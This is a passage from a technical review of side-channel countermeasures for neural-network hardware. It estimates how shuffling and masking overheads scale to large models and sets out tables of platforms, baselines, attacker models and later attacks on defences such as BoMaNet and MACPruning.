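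The effect of network size on the overhead of software shuffling depends on how often the program draws a new order. If it draws one for every neuron, both the shuffling and the multiplications grow in proportion to the number of weights. This fits the measurements for the four fully connected programs, where the overhead stays between 59% and 87% while the number of weights ranges from 58,000 to 1.3 million. If the program draws one order for a whole layer, the shuffling grows with the number of inputs but the multiplications grow with the number of weights, so the percentage overhead falls as layers get wider. This is why Puškáč and colleagues' overhead relative to ordinary shuffling fell from 4% to 0.49% when the layer grew from 100 to 1,000 neurons.

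Those measurements come from microcontrollers. On a processor with a cache, or on a GPU that fetches neighbouring weights together, a random order could slow memory access, adding far more time than the shuffling itself. None of these experiments measured that effect.

Masking overheads are the hardest to extrapolate. Dubey and colleagues expect them to grow roughly in proportion to the number of neurons, layers and bits per value. That is plausible if the design doesn't split the weights. A chip can multiply a masked input by an 8-bit weight by adding up to eight shifted copies of the input, so the number of masked additions grows in proportion to the number of bits. If the design splits the weights too, it has to combine every bit of the weight with every bit of the input, which takes 64 masked AND operations for two 8-bit numbers. The overhead then grows with the square of the number of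 bits.

Generating random numbers could also become a bottleneck. BoMaNet's masked adder has three masked AND gates for each of its 20 bits, and each gate needs a fresh random bit for every addition. At 24 MHz and one addition per cycle, that is about 1.4 billion random bits a second, compared with 32 million for BlackJack at the same clock speed. Data-centre chips perform more than a trillion additions a second, and masking a trillion this way would take about 60 trillion random bits.

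Memory may become the limit even sooner. BoMaNet keeps the whole network on the chip and fills nearly all of the memory there. Eight-bit weights would need about eight times as much space, so the designer would have to use external memory, and an attacker could then watch the traffic to it.

For a language model with 8 billion 16-bit weights, splitting every weight into two shares would increase storage from 16 to 32 gigabytes. The chip normally reads all the weights to produce each token, and when it serves one user, its speed depends mostly on those reads. The time per token would therefore roughly double, not counting any time added by the masked arithmetic.

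Given these estimates, BoMaNet's 3.5% overhead can't be used as a forecast for large models, though masking them may still be feasible. A forecast would require building and measuring at least one full layer of such a model, with its real number format and memory system.

### What a fair table should report

A useful comparison needs eight pieces of information for each defence: the baseline, the absolute overhead, the platform, the network, the secret, the attacker, the number of traces and any later attacks. The next two tables give these for four of the defences.

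| Defence | Platform | Network | Baseline | Absolute cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoMaNet | Spartan-6 FPGA, 24 MHz | Digit classifier, 2.8 million single-bit weights | Unmasked design with one adder: 2,958 LUTs and flip-flops, 119 ms | 14,499 more LUTs and flip-flops, about 4 ms |
| BlackJack | Cortex-M0+, simulated at 24 MHz | Seven small programs, 16-bit numbers | Same programs, unshuffled | 1,280 bits of registers plus control circuits and a random number generator; milliseconds not reported |
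| Software shuffling, ordinary Fisher-Yates | Same as BlackJack | Same as BlackJack | Same as BlackJack | One division for each item in each shuffled list; milliseconds not reported |
| MACPruning with map | Cortex-M4, 168 MHz | MobileNetV2, 8-bit weights | Same network, all pixels used | About 11.5 more cycles per first-layer multiplication, 1.6 points of accuracy |

| Defence | Secret | Attacker | Traces | Later attacks |
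|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoMaNet | Weights and biases | Knows the circuit, chooses inputs, measures power | No first-order leak in 2 million, except while loading pixels | None known on this design; heat-induced leakage broke a successor |
| BlackJack | Weights | Measures power, uses ordinary correlation analysis | Attack failed with 1,000, using orders loaded in advance | None known |
| Software shuffling, ordinary Fisher-Yates | Weights | Also trains a classifier on the division step | One trace reveals the order used in that run | Broken by Ganesan and colleagues |
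| MACPruning with map | First-layer weights | Knows the program, chooses inputs, measures EM signals | Loss of signal without the map, measured with 100,000; no attempt to recover weights from the protected network | 24 of 25 important weights recovered in *Double Strike* |

ModuloNET, the successor in the first row, uses modular arithmetic. Puškáč and colleagues cite an attack that broke it. The attack may not work on BoMaNet, which masks its values differently, but its success against ModuloNET is a good reason to test BoMaNet too.

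Absolute overheads are the hardest entries to fill in. Ganesan and colleagues report percentages for BlackJack and for software shuffling, but not the running times used to calculate them. Readers can rank the two because they share a baseline, but can't tell how many milliseconds either would add to a product. Reporting cycle counts for the protected and unprotected versions, as the BoMaNet paper does, would solve this and also let readers catch errors like the ones above.

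Publishing the code matters almost as much as publishing the figures. MACPruning's code is unpublished, and it may leak somewhat differently from the version that the *Double Strike* team wrote and attacked. That team has released its code, analysis tools and recorded traces, so others can check the attack or test a repaired version on the same data.

A comparison table also needs a date, because later attacks can undermine the protection it lists. *Double Strike* presented an attack on MACPruning within a year of that defence's publication. A table compiled between the two papers would have listed MACPruning as providing a million-fold gain in protection for 0.61% more time.
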